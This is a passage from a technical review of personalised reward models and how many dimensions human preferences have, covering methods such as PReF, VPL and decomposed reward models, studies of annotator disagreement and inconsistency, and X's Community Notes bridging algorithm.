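Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether people like the responses that PReF selects. They recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts, each with two responses, and could choose either response or neither. PReF used the volunteer's first 15 choices to estimate their weights. For the other 15 prompts, the volunteer compared an ordinary GPT-4o response with a version that GPT-4o had revised to suit those weights. The volunteers did not know that the study had two parts.

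The personalised versions won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The basis rewards came entirely from the simulated Attributes users, so traits such as length and formality seem to matter to real people too. Some volunteers preferred the personalised version almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of traits may have left out what these indifferent volunteers cared about.

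The study cannot separate personal taste from taste the volunteers shared. If nearly all of them liked confident, informal answers, PReF would have learned similar weights for everyone, and a single style used for everyone could have won just as often. Showing each volunteer some responses tailored to somebody else would have tested this. The volunteers were also a narrow group, and the researchers had asked for short, single-paragraph responses, which left less room for differences in length or structure.

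### User types

A simpler approach sorts people into a few types and gives each type its own reward function, so each person puts all their weight on one basis reward. Identifying someone's type can take very few questions. In the earlier example of a population with opposed tastes in length, three choices in the same direction identify that type with 99.7% certainty if the responses in each pair differ by one unit.

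Chen and colleagues compared PAL with a method of this kind, developed by Xinyu Li and colleagues, on the summaries labelled by length. With five types, Li's method was 91.1% accurate for people in the training data, about the same as a version with separate parameters for each person and slightly below PAL's 92.8%. Its accuracy for new people was only 54.6%, but it gave all of them the same default instead of using a few of their choices to assign each person to a type. The result is therefore weak evidence against using types.

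Sorting people into types becomes impractical when they combine tastes freely. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users like or dislike each of 13 features independently, so describing them all would take 8,192 types, while 13 basis rewards are enough. But if people fall into a few separate groups, a model with continuous weights has more to learn than necessary.

### Latent-variable models

VPL does not assume that people's rewards are weighted sums. One network, the encoder, reads several of a person's choices and produces a list of numbers z, together with a measure of how uncertain each number is. Another network takes z and a response and returns a score. Training maximises

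expected log-likelihood of the person's choices − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where q(z) is the encoder's distribution for this person, p(z) is a fixed distribution for people in general, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The second term discourages the encoder from claiming to know more about a person than their choices justify.

This flexibility helps when features interact, as when someone wants long answers about history but short ones about code. A weighted sum can express this preference only if the basis rewards treat length separately for the two subjects, whereas VPL's scoring network could learn the combination directly. VPL also adapts quickly to a new person, because its encoder needs only one pass over their choices.

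In simulations, VPL is robust to careless answers. It still beat earlier methods when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the choices given to its encoder. It matched the pooled model when they reversed half, which leaves no information about the person, and when all the simulated users had the same preferences.

More choices do not always help VPL. On Attributes, it scored 78% after five answers, slightly ahead of PReF, but only 80% after both 10 and 20, while PReF rose to 85%. Bose and colleagues saw the same pattern on real data and found that z hardly changed as people supplied more examples. On a test with four kinds of simulated users, Barreto and colleagues' method scored 61.6% and VPL 61.5% for users in the training data. VPL's flexibility, an advantage in theory, has therefore not yet led to better predictions for real people. Poddar and colleagues note that large datasets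 of choices by diverse people did not exist when they developed VPL.

### Written profiles

Another alternative is to describe a person in words and have a language model predict what they would like. The person can write the description, or a language model can write it from their earlier choices, as in the SynthesizeMe method.

Profiles have an advantage when options share no features. A parent choosing a baby name could write that they had a close friend called B and want a name that works in two languages. Basis rewards learned from other people would not capture the friendship, but a language model can use the information immediately. People can also read and correct a profile, which is difficult with a list of weights.

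However, people may not know what they like or be able to explain it. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with the instructions that PRISM participants had written for an AI system. Responses that followed the written instructions beat ordinary responses 61.9% of the time. PReF's responses beat ordinary responses 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten.

In this test, a language model playing the participant did the judging, and PReF had learned its basis rewards from the same kind of simulated judgments. PReF could therefore adapt to the judge's habits, which the written instructions could not do. In a fair test, the participants themselves would judge.

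Barreto and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten of a simulated user's choices and asked them to predict another. Both did no better than chance, while a model built on reward features predicted correctly about 70% of the time. But the simulated users had arbitrary tastes, such as liking adverbs and disliking synonyms, that there is no reason to expect in a real person. Both language models also date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can infer from a real person's choices.

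*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises the more general objection that methods that put information about a person into a shared model depend on the quality of that information, and a few choices may support only a rough description of the person. A few choices may not determine the weights on basis rewards either.

### Comparisons from 2026

Newer methods keep the basis rewards and are designed to find better weights from little data. Cai and colleagues do this by learning good starting weights. For each person in the training data, their method begins with the same weights, adjusts them using some of the person's choices, and measures how well the adjusted weights predict the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the basis rewards to improve those predictions, counting people more heavily if their choices are hard to predict. They report that the method consistently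 outperformed the alternatives they tested, including pooled Bradley–Terry, VPL, PAL and LoRe.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine VPL's encoder with basis rewards. Their method describes each person by a range of possible positions and gives more weight to the basis rewards closest to that range. It also makes predictions more cautious when the basis rewards disagree, by dividing the difference in reward by

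√(1 + π·s²/8)

where s² is the weighted variance of the differences on the separate basis rewards. In the example with responses P and Q, Q leads by −2 on detail and 1.5 on plain wording. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the average lead is 0.45 and the variance is 2.57, so the adjusted lead is 0.32 and the probability of choosing Q falls from 61% to 58%.

This adjustment treats mixed weights as a sign of uncertainty. That is sensible when the system knows little about a person, but a person may consistently want both detail and plain wording. Lee, Kweon and colleagues report that their method beat pooled Bradley–Terry, VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF on PersonalLLM, TL;DR and PRISM, for both known and new people.

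Each of these papers proposes the method that wins its comparison, so the rankings are less reliable than a neutral group's would be. Results can change a lot when someone else runs a method on different data, as Bose and colleagues' results for PAL and VPL show. Even the best of the leading reward models was right only 75.9% of the time on a 2026 benchmark of individual preferences cited in *PEBS* (2026), which adjusts reward models for differences in how raters use a scale from 0 to 100.

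Higher accuracy may not lead to better responses either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by their accuracy on three benchmarks and by the quality of the language models trained with them. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the correlation was 0.14 for a benchmark based on PRISM, 0.03 for one based on Chatbot Arena and 0.37 for the paper's own. When the reward models instead picked the best of several responses, the correlations were 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26. A reward model can predict most recorded choices correctly and still wrongly score the unusual responses that a language model produces once it is trained to score highly. Live trials such as PRISM-X avoid this problem by collecting people's opinions of the personalised responses themselves.

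## Recorded judgments of text: how many dimensions they contain

Personalised reward models assume a few shared features. Other researchers start with recorded judgments and try to count the features in them. They have reported 20, 21 and 32, but they were counting different things: directions that help predict votes on one topic, reasons a language model gave for people's choices, and ways in which pairs of responses differ. Most of the counts do not measure how people differ, which requires knowing who made each choice. A low count can also mean that the responses were too similar, that people answered inconsistently, or that each person answered too few questions.

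### Twenty-one reasons for choosing

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, report that 21 categories of preference capture more than 89% of the variation across individuals. They used 18,319 English conversations from Chatbot Arena in which two models each gave one answer and the user voted for one of the two.

1. GPT-4o read the question, both answers and the user's choice, and listed the most likely reasons for it. This produced 4,469 different labels.
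2. GPT-4o grouped similar labels into 230 categories.
3. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the conversations.

Clarity appeared in 48% of the conversations, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29%, and conciseness and relevance in 15% each. Most choices had two labels.

The 89% is the share of labels that belong to the 21 categories, so it measures how well the categories cover GPT-4o's explanations. The paper describes it as a share of the 4,469 unique labels, but its label counts for the 21 categories add up to 2,752, or 62%. The 89% may come from counting a label each time it occurs.

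Neither figure measures variation across individuals, because the method ignores who cast each vote. If all users wanted clear and accurate answers, GPT-4o would produce many labels for clarity and accuracy even though nobody disagreed. The number of categories also differs from the number of dimensions, because GPT-4o had to phrase each preference as wanting more of something. Thoroughness and conciseness therefore became two categories, although a single axis for length could cover much of both.

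The method is also biased towards shared reasons, because GPT-4o can only suggest reasons that are evident in the text. If a parent rejected a baby name because of a disliked uncle, GPT-4o would have no information about the uncle and might suggest that the other name was easier to pronounce.

To check the labels, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people 20 pairs of answers each, told them which answer most people preferred, and asked them to select the likely reasons. The participants selected GPT-4o's reason about 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time. The paper concludes from this that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real preferences. But the participants were explaining someone else's choice from the same text that GPT-4o had seen, so their answers show that GPT-4o's explanations are plausible but not that they are the users' actual reasons.

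The labels identify real differences between answers. Training a model on choices labelled "concise" made its answers about 60% shorter. The mix of reasons also varied by subject. Humour was almost never a reason in conversations about computing but was much more common in those about the arts and humanities.

### Components of the comparisons

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for dimensions in the embeddings instead. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. For each comparison, the method subtracts the embedding φ of the rejected response from that of the chosen one:

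z = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)

It then computes the matrix Σ, the average of z·zᵀ. The eigenvectors of Σ are the principal components, and each one serves as a basis reward. The result is called a decomposed reward model. To adapt it to a new user, the method gives more weight to the components that best predict a few of that user's choices.

The components describe how responses differ, and people's choices have little influence on them. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, but z·zᵀ stays the same. If the method first subtracts the average of z, as Luo and colleagues assume in their derivation, the choices can affect the components only through that average. For example, if the responses in a dataset differed greatly in length and slightly in humour, and everyone picked the funnier response, the first component would be length, even though length didn't affect anyone's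 choice.

Luo and colleagues applied the method to about 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. They tested the first 100 components on pairs of responses that differ in qualities such as humour or scientific rigour. With one of their embeddings, the best component for humour was right 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model. The best of 100 random guessers would be right only about 64% of the time on 80 or so pairs, so this component tracks humour.

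Their main test used these same qualities as the "users" instead of people. Each method used five examples of a quality to predict the remaining choices.

| Method | Accuracy with Gemma-2B | Accuracy with Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random directions (better of two versions) | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

With Gemma-2B, random directions provided 13 of the 19 points gained over the single reward. Much of this gain therefore comes from having many directions and a few examples for choosing among them. The components add to it, but this test cannot determine how many are needed to describe differences between people.

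### Features that divide people

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, the features that vary between responses, from its expressed preferences, the features that predict people's choices. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each difference between two embeddings using a few features from a longer list. A language model then describes each feature in words.

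For each of seven datasets, they used 32 features, about four of which were active in each pair. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. On average, the features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

One of the datasets, Community Alignment, records who made each choice, so the researchers could measure disagreement between people. For annotator a, they modelled the chance of choosing a response as

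P = σ(α + β(a)·z + γ·ℓ)

where z is now the difference in one feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ is the logistic function. The weights β(a) vary between annotators with a standard deviation of τ, so a larger τ means that people disagree more about the feature.

Annotators differed most over whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists, with a τ of 0.42. The next highest τ was 0.22. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs under the model. This is direct evidence that real people can have opposite tastes on a shared feature. However, learning each person's weight on this feature from 16 conversations improved predictions by only 1.1%.

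The effect of a feature also depends on the dataset and can vary from prompt to prompt. Flippant jokes made a response more popular on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less popular in HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these judgments could learn to penalise the topic even in answers to questions where sustainability matters.

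### Votes in online deliberations

Blair and colleagues tested the ideal-point model on political and social questions. Their 11 datasets cover 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements, and come from surveys and from Remesh and Polis, two platforms where people write statements and vote on each other's. In each test, a model is given a text that a participant wrote and two statements, and must identify which statement the participant rated higher.

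The model treats the participant's own text a as the clue to their ideal point and scores a statement x as

u = −‖Lᵀψ(a) − Lᵀψ(x)‖²

where ψ is an ordinary text embedding and Lᵀ is a linear map to a smaller space. Blair and colleagues fitted a separate map for each dataset using some participants' votes, then tested it on other participants. With 20 dimensions it was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for similarity in the original embedding. They tried between 1 and 100 dimensions, and accuracy stopped improving at 20.

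Twenty dimensions is far more than the one or two axes of most political maps, but some may be needed to recognise the same opinion in different words, so participants did not necessarily disagree in 20 ways. The datasets also average only 133 participants each, so there could be further dimensions that the data are too sparse to reveal. Since the test participants could vote on the same statements as other participants, some of the accuracy may come from learning which statements almost everyone likes.

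A second test separates opinion from wording. GPT-4o rewrote participants' texts once with the same opinion in different words and once with the opposite opinion in similar words. A good model should place the version with the same opinion closer to the original, but ordinary embeddings usually placed the version with the opposite opinion closer.

| Embedding | Real votes | Rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
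| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |

An accuracy of 6% is much worse than guessing and means the embedding almost always follows the wording. These embeddings do better on real votes, probably because people who share an opinion often use similar words. The 875 rewritten examples are deliberately difficult, and their correct answers come from GPT-4o's instructions, not from anyone's votes.

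Blair and colleagues then changed one assumption of the ideal-point model at a time.

| Model | Real votes | Rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal-point model | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Neural network in place of the linear map | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| Separate maps for participants' texts and statements | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Inner product in place of distance | 77.9% | 73.3% |

The neural network did worse on both tests, which suggests that the embedding already contained the relevant directions and that the extra flexibility led to overfitting. An inner product, which lets people always want more of something, predicted the real votes as well as distance did, so those votes do not show that people have ideal points. Distance did better only on the rewritten texts.

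### One map for every topic

A map fitted to votes on the minimum wage may be useless for votes on Brexit. To build one embedding that works for any topic, Blair and colleagues generated opinions on 2,000 political and social issues and had GPT-4o rewrite them in the same two ways. They then trained the embedding to place texts with the same opinion closer together than texts with the same wording.

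In ordinary data, opinion and wording usually favour the same statement, so a model can rely on either, but in the rewritten examples they conflict. Blair and colleagues prove that if wording favours the wrong text on average, even after accounting for opinion, reducing the weight on wording lowers the expected loss.

Training raised the accuracy of sentence-T5-XL from 48.3% to 80.0% on the rewritten texts, but only from 65.2% to 68.6% on real votes. Its accuracy on real votes was still nine points below that of the topic-specific maps, which became more accurate than the general embedding after about 50 labelled comparisons from a topic.

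Blair and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that preferences have a part common to all topics and a part that can be learned only from votes on the topic. If so, the directions that matter change with the topic. But the general embedding was trained on synthetic texts and the topic-specific maps were fitted to real votes, so the gap also reflects the difference in training data. Fitting a map to the votes on ten datasets and testing it on the eleventh would be a fairer comparison.

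### Responses that are too much alike

Participants in a deliberation can write statements that nobody else has thought of, but annotators of AI responses usually choose from whatever a language model produces. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that these responses vary too little to reveal some of the main differences in people's values (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

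The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. For each request, participants chose among four responses: a default response from the language model Llama-3.3-70B, two that the researchers had selected from opposite ends of a value dimension, and a balanced one that they had also selected.

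The analysis used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional and religious values with secular and rational ones, and the other contrasts survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, with self-expression values.

Participants' average scores centred on the balanced responses but spread widely in both directions in every country. The researchers also gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions.

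Some of the spread among people is probably due to chance. Each participant saw about seven requests on each dimension, if the two were equally common. If someone picked at random among the three selected responses, their average score would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores average over more requests, so they vary less by chance. But chance does not explain why the models are all on one side of the average person.

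The lack of variety affects preference data because annotators usually choose from at most four responses. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses independently from one model, the usual method, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained one reflecting survival values. They then asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. This raised the shares to 60% and 53%. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely.

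They next tested whether a model could learn preferences from each kind of data. They took requests from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose the response that better matched a given value. GPT-4o applied the same preference every time, so only the responses differed between the kinds of data. Models fine-tuned on independently drawn responses beat their original versions on the given value only slightly more often than chance, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on varied responses from a single model won about 70% to 90% of the time.

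The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Movva and colleagues confirm that the method changed what the data can measure, since responses in PRISM differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, while those in Community Alignment differ more in content. Even so, annotators disagreed most about whether responses should use paragraphs or lists.

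This remedy may still leave out features that matter to people, because a model writing deliberately diverse responses will vary them in ways that it associates with diversity. For example, four baby names chosen to represent diverse values would not reveal that a parent had a friend with one of the names.

### The same person, asked twice

A model can't predict a choice that a person would not repeat. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study of assistants that remember their users, includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one of which used information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

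Participants preferred the same response again in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the other cases may not be reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same".

This rate limits how accurate any model can be. If a person picks the response they usually favour with probability p, two independent choices agree with probability

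p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 68% when p is 80%. If p varies from pair to pair, its average is lower, so even a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would be right at most 80% of the time. Because there were only 75 comparisons, the true limit could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 88%. It would be higher if many of the mismatches were ties. The limit could differ for other kinds of responses, but it suggests that an accuracy in the seventies may be close to the best possible.

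In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that some annotations record no preference at all. They draw on decades of research on unstable survey answers. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

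The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the content gave people no basis for a preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave a rating of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes, and one seemed to be a genuine but unsettled opinion.

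The 44 cases were selected for their large differences, so they do not show how often people are inconsistent. They came from a set of 683 pairs of very similar items, and scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of those pairs. A change in score also does not necessarily change the result of a comparison. PRISM's participants saw several responses together, so someone may have given the greeting a higher score when the alternatives were worse.

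Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated harm 13 points higher on average. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. But part of the pattern could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering could then remove people with moderate views, and the remaining annotators would appear to agree more than the original group did.

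### How data hide differences

Inconsistent answers, few answers per person and similar responses make it harder to estimate how an individual differs from the average. A model with little evidence about someone should predict that they are close to average, so real differences disappear from its predictions.

Movva and colleagues' estimates help show how large this effect can be. Suppose people's weights on a feature have a standard deviation of τ, and that the difference between two responses on that feature has a typical size of s. One choice adds at most s²/4 to the precision of the estimate of a person's weight. After n choices, the share of the variation between people that a model can recover is therefore at most about

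τ² / (τ² + 4/(n·s²))

If a fraction q of answers is random, the term 4/(n·s²) must also be divided by about (1 − q)². The table applies this to Movva and colleagues' two most divisive features, with s = 1 unless stated otherwise. The columns are for about four comparisons per person, as in the experiments with LoRe on PRISM, and for the median number per person in the full PRISM dataset and in Community Alignment.

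| | 4 comparisons | 19 comparisons | 67 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs or lists (τ = 0.42) | 15% | 46% | 75% |
| Same, with 40% of answers random | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Same, with responses a fifth as varied | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| Second most divisive feature (τ = 0.22) | 5% | 19% | 45% |

With 19 comparisons per person, a model could learn a good deal about who prefers paragraphs but little about the second feature. If people also differed on dozens of weaker features, each would be almost undetectable, and a researcher who added dimensions until accuracy stopped rising would include too few.

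A dimension of preference can also stay hidden when the responses differ little along it, no matter how many questions each person answers. If people disagree equally about length and spirituality, but the responses vary five times as much in length, then length accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the variation in people's predicted choices, and their preferences would look one-dimensional.

Noise has the opposite effect on tests that require an exact fit, where a few careless ballots can make preferences look more complex.

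Collecting many judgments of the same responses helps distinguish disagreement from noise. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) did this for alternative answers to open-ended questions. Scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges matched people's ratings less closely when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. These models can therefore have high average accuracy mostly because of pairs on which people agree.

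### Whether values must be low-dimensional

Some people argue that human values must have few dimensions, or AI systems could never learn them. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that evolution could shape human motivation only through a small number of simple channels. It bases its calculation on a 2004 result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about learning a reward by watching an expert. In their setting, it is enough to see

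m ≥ (2k / (ε²·(1 − γ)²)) · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features that the reward depends on, γ determines how far ahead the expert plans, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the chance of failure. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ten features require about 120 million demonstrations and 1,000 features about 21 billion. The post concludes that learning would be hopeless in the second case.

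The formula does not support that conclusion, because it shows that a certain number of demonstrations is always enough but does not prove that a learner with fewer would fail. The post's author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

The post also cites decomposed reward models as evidence that a few dimensions capture most of the variation in preferences, but the components of these models mainly describe how responses differ. A commenter instead cited the finding that training a language model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in many others, and that one or a few directions inside the network often control the change. Another commenter replied that a model may also have a single direction for elephants, but that this does not make elephants simple, because the direction relies on everything else the model has learned about them. They also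 doubted that simple channels in the brain would lead to simple values, since people also learn their values from complicated experiences.

To test whether values have about ten dimensions, the post proposes checking whether predictions improve quickly as a person answers more questions about values, then level off after about 150 comparisons. The median annotator in PRISM or Community Alignment made far fewer. Even with enough comparisons, accuracy could level off for other reasons, either because people's inconsistency limits how well their choices can be predicted or because the responses they compared varied in only ten ways.

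## Systems in use and live trials: Community Notes, Polis and personalised models

X (formerly Twitter) uses a one-dimensional model to choose which fact-checking notes appear under posts. The discussion platform Polis draws a two-dimensional map of its participants' opinions. Researchers have also tested personalised language models on the same people whose judgments trained them. People have liked the results in all three cases, but a note or an answer can be popular for reasons unrelated to the model used.

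### How Community Notes chooses notes

Community Notes lets users of X write short notes that correct posts or add context. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, scored as 1, 0.5 and 0. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach known as bridging.

The core model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

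rating(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u)·f(n)

The constant μ is the general level of ratings, and the rater term i(u) is higher for people who rate generously. The rater factor f(u) and the note factor f(n) are positions on a single axis. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side, and lowers it when on opposite sides. The program fits all these numbers using only the ratings. X selects notes by the note term i(n), which estimates the approval that viewpoint does not explain.

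For example, suppose that raters have factors of +1 or −1, and that the constant and the rater terms are zero. Nine raters on the positive side like a note, and one on the negative side dislikes it, so its average rating is 0.9. To fit these ratings, i(n) + f(n) must be 1 and i(n) − f(n) must be 0, so the note term i(n) and the factor f(n) are both 0.5. Four of the five raters on each side like a second note. Its average is lower, at 0.8, but its factor is zero and its note term is 0.8, so it ranks above the first. In this simple case, the note term is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, however many raters each side has.

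The real program also penalises large numbers. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) calculates that the penalty on the note term has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. The penalty on the factors is five times weaker, so the program explains approval by viewpoint where it can. A note must have a note term of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and meet further conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. The table applies the penalties to the two notes.

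| | Average rating | Note term, no penalty | Note term, with penalties | Note factor, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine likes on one side, one dislike on the other | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Four likes out of five on each side | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0 |

The first note fails both tests, and the second only just passes. With k ratings, a note needs an average of at least

0.40 · (1 + 8.97/k)

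after subtracting what the constant, the rater terms and the factors explain. That is 0.76 for ten ratings but 0.44 for a hundred. Approval can even count against a note. If the model expects a generous rater to give 0.7, a rating of "helpful" leaves only 0.3 for the note, which lowers the note term if it was at 0.40.

X recalculates the scores every hour and locks a note's status two weeks after the note is written. It has added other scoring models, including separate ones for certain topics and groups of users and, since late 2025, a "Gaussian" model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that all these models still give each person a single factor. According to its documentation, X uses a single factor to avoid overfitting and expects to add dimensions as the data grow.

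### What the axis measures

The program receives no information about anyone's politics, but its axis largely matches the left–right divide. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that compared the axis with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries. The axis matched a left–right scale and partly matched a scale of hostility to elites.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one factor is enough by fitting X's public ratings with different numbers of factors and predicting held-out ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no factors, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The first factor removes 33% of the squared error left by the constant, rater terms and note terms, the second removes another 8%, and the third removes almost nothing.

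They also repeated the two-factor fit after shuffling the ratings. Predictions did not improve, yet the two factors still accounted for equal shares of the variation between notes. A large share of the variation is therefore not evidence that a dimension is real, but better predictions of new ratings are.

Raters' positions on the second axis also help predict their ratings on topics that were not used to estimate those positions. To test whether the axis only captured the topics of the notes, the researchers estimated raters' positions from notes on eight topics and used them to predict ratings of notes on two others, COVID and Ukraine. The second axis reduced the error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, compared with 0.049 and 0.031 for the first axis.

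Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, based on the topics at its extremes. They did not measure trust directly, and the second dimension in the COVID and Ukraine test did not clearly match the one in their main fit. Region and language may explain part of the axis. The table gives their results for five topics.

| Topic | Average distance from the centre, first axis | Average position, second axis | Share of notes shown |
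|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | −0.05 | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.31 | −0.20 | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.44 | −0.19 | 9.0% |
| Elections | 0.50 | −0.05 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | −0.03 | 6.7% |

X rarely shows notes that divide people along the second axis, even when they hardly divide left from right. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divide left from right, X showed 71.5% of those nearest the centre of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. A two-factor model with the same publication rule would not show the notes that divide people along the second axis either, because fewer people find them helpful overall and their note terms are low in both fits. But the one-factor model does not capture the support these notes have from people at one end of that axis.

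A missing axis can also make one-sided approval look like broad approval. Suppose 18 people like a note and two dislike it. The 18 trust institutions and the two distrust them, and each group is half left-wing and half right-wing. The average rating is then 0.9 on each political side. Without penalties, a left–right model would give a note term of 0.9, but adding the second axis would lower it to 0.5. This error seems small on average in X's data. For notes that hardly divide left from right but are furthest from the centre of the second axis, the average note term is 0.58 in Andreou and Sirivianos's one-factor fit and 0.56 in their two-factor fit.

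### Notes that X never shows

Most Community Notes never appear on X. Laprevotte counted 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, of which X showed 91,670, or 10.7%. Fortune (2025) reported on an earlier study that found more than 90% of notes went unpublished.

Many of these notes have enough agreement among raters but too few ratings. About 530,000 of the unshown notes met all the other conditions of Laprevotte's reconstruction of the core model. A third of them would also have reached a note term of 0.40 if they had received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Among the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 69% received no usable ratings after their third day.

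X shows 7.8% of Community Notes written in Greek, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The median Greek note has 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek share rose to 11.7%. Notes can therefore go unshown because few people rated them, so we can't use unshown notes to measure how often people on the two sides disagree.

### Whether good notes confirm the model

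Laprevotte cites studies in which notes that X displayed reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. This is evidence that the notes are useful, but much weaker evidence that people's views lie on a line.

If X placed raters on the axis at random, a note that 80% of people like would still have about 80% approval on both sides, so it would still pass with enough ratings. Only notes with one-sided support can show that the axis is wrong, and few published notes are like this. On the median note that X shows, 6.7% of ratings are "not helpful", so most of these notes would probably do well on almost any axis.

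Different formulas can also select equally popular notes. Laprevotte proposes a rule that ignores the note term and the note factor. It totals the support, opposition and number of ratings from each side of the axis. Subject to some further safeguards, it then publishes any note that does at least as well on every total as five notes X published earlier. Applied to past data, the rule would have added 35,945 notes.

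To compare them, Laprevotte used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, since ordinary raters choose what to rate. These people found the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, and the notes that only X's system published 86.5%. The result suggests that X's exact formula is not essential, but the axis may still be needed, because the new rule uses it to sort raters into sides.

Using a system also changes the data it collects. An account's factor depends on its past ratings, so someone who wants to promote a note could first imitate the other side's ratings and then rate the note helpful, which would look like agreement across the divide. The most active tenth of raters supply 61.5% of the ratings in Andreou and Sirivianos's data, so they strongly influence where the axis lies.

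### Training AI writers on the note term

In 2025, researchers from several universities and X proposed using the same model to train AI systems to write notes (Li, De and colleagues, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*). They call their three-step method reinforcement learning from community feedback.

1. Train a reward model to predict how various kinds of users would rate a note.
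2. Calculate the note term that these predicted ratings would produce.
3. Train a language model to write notes with a high predicted note term.

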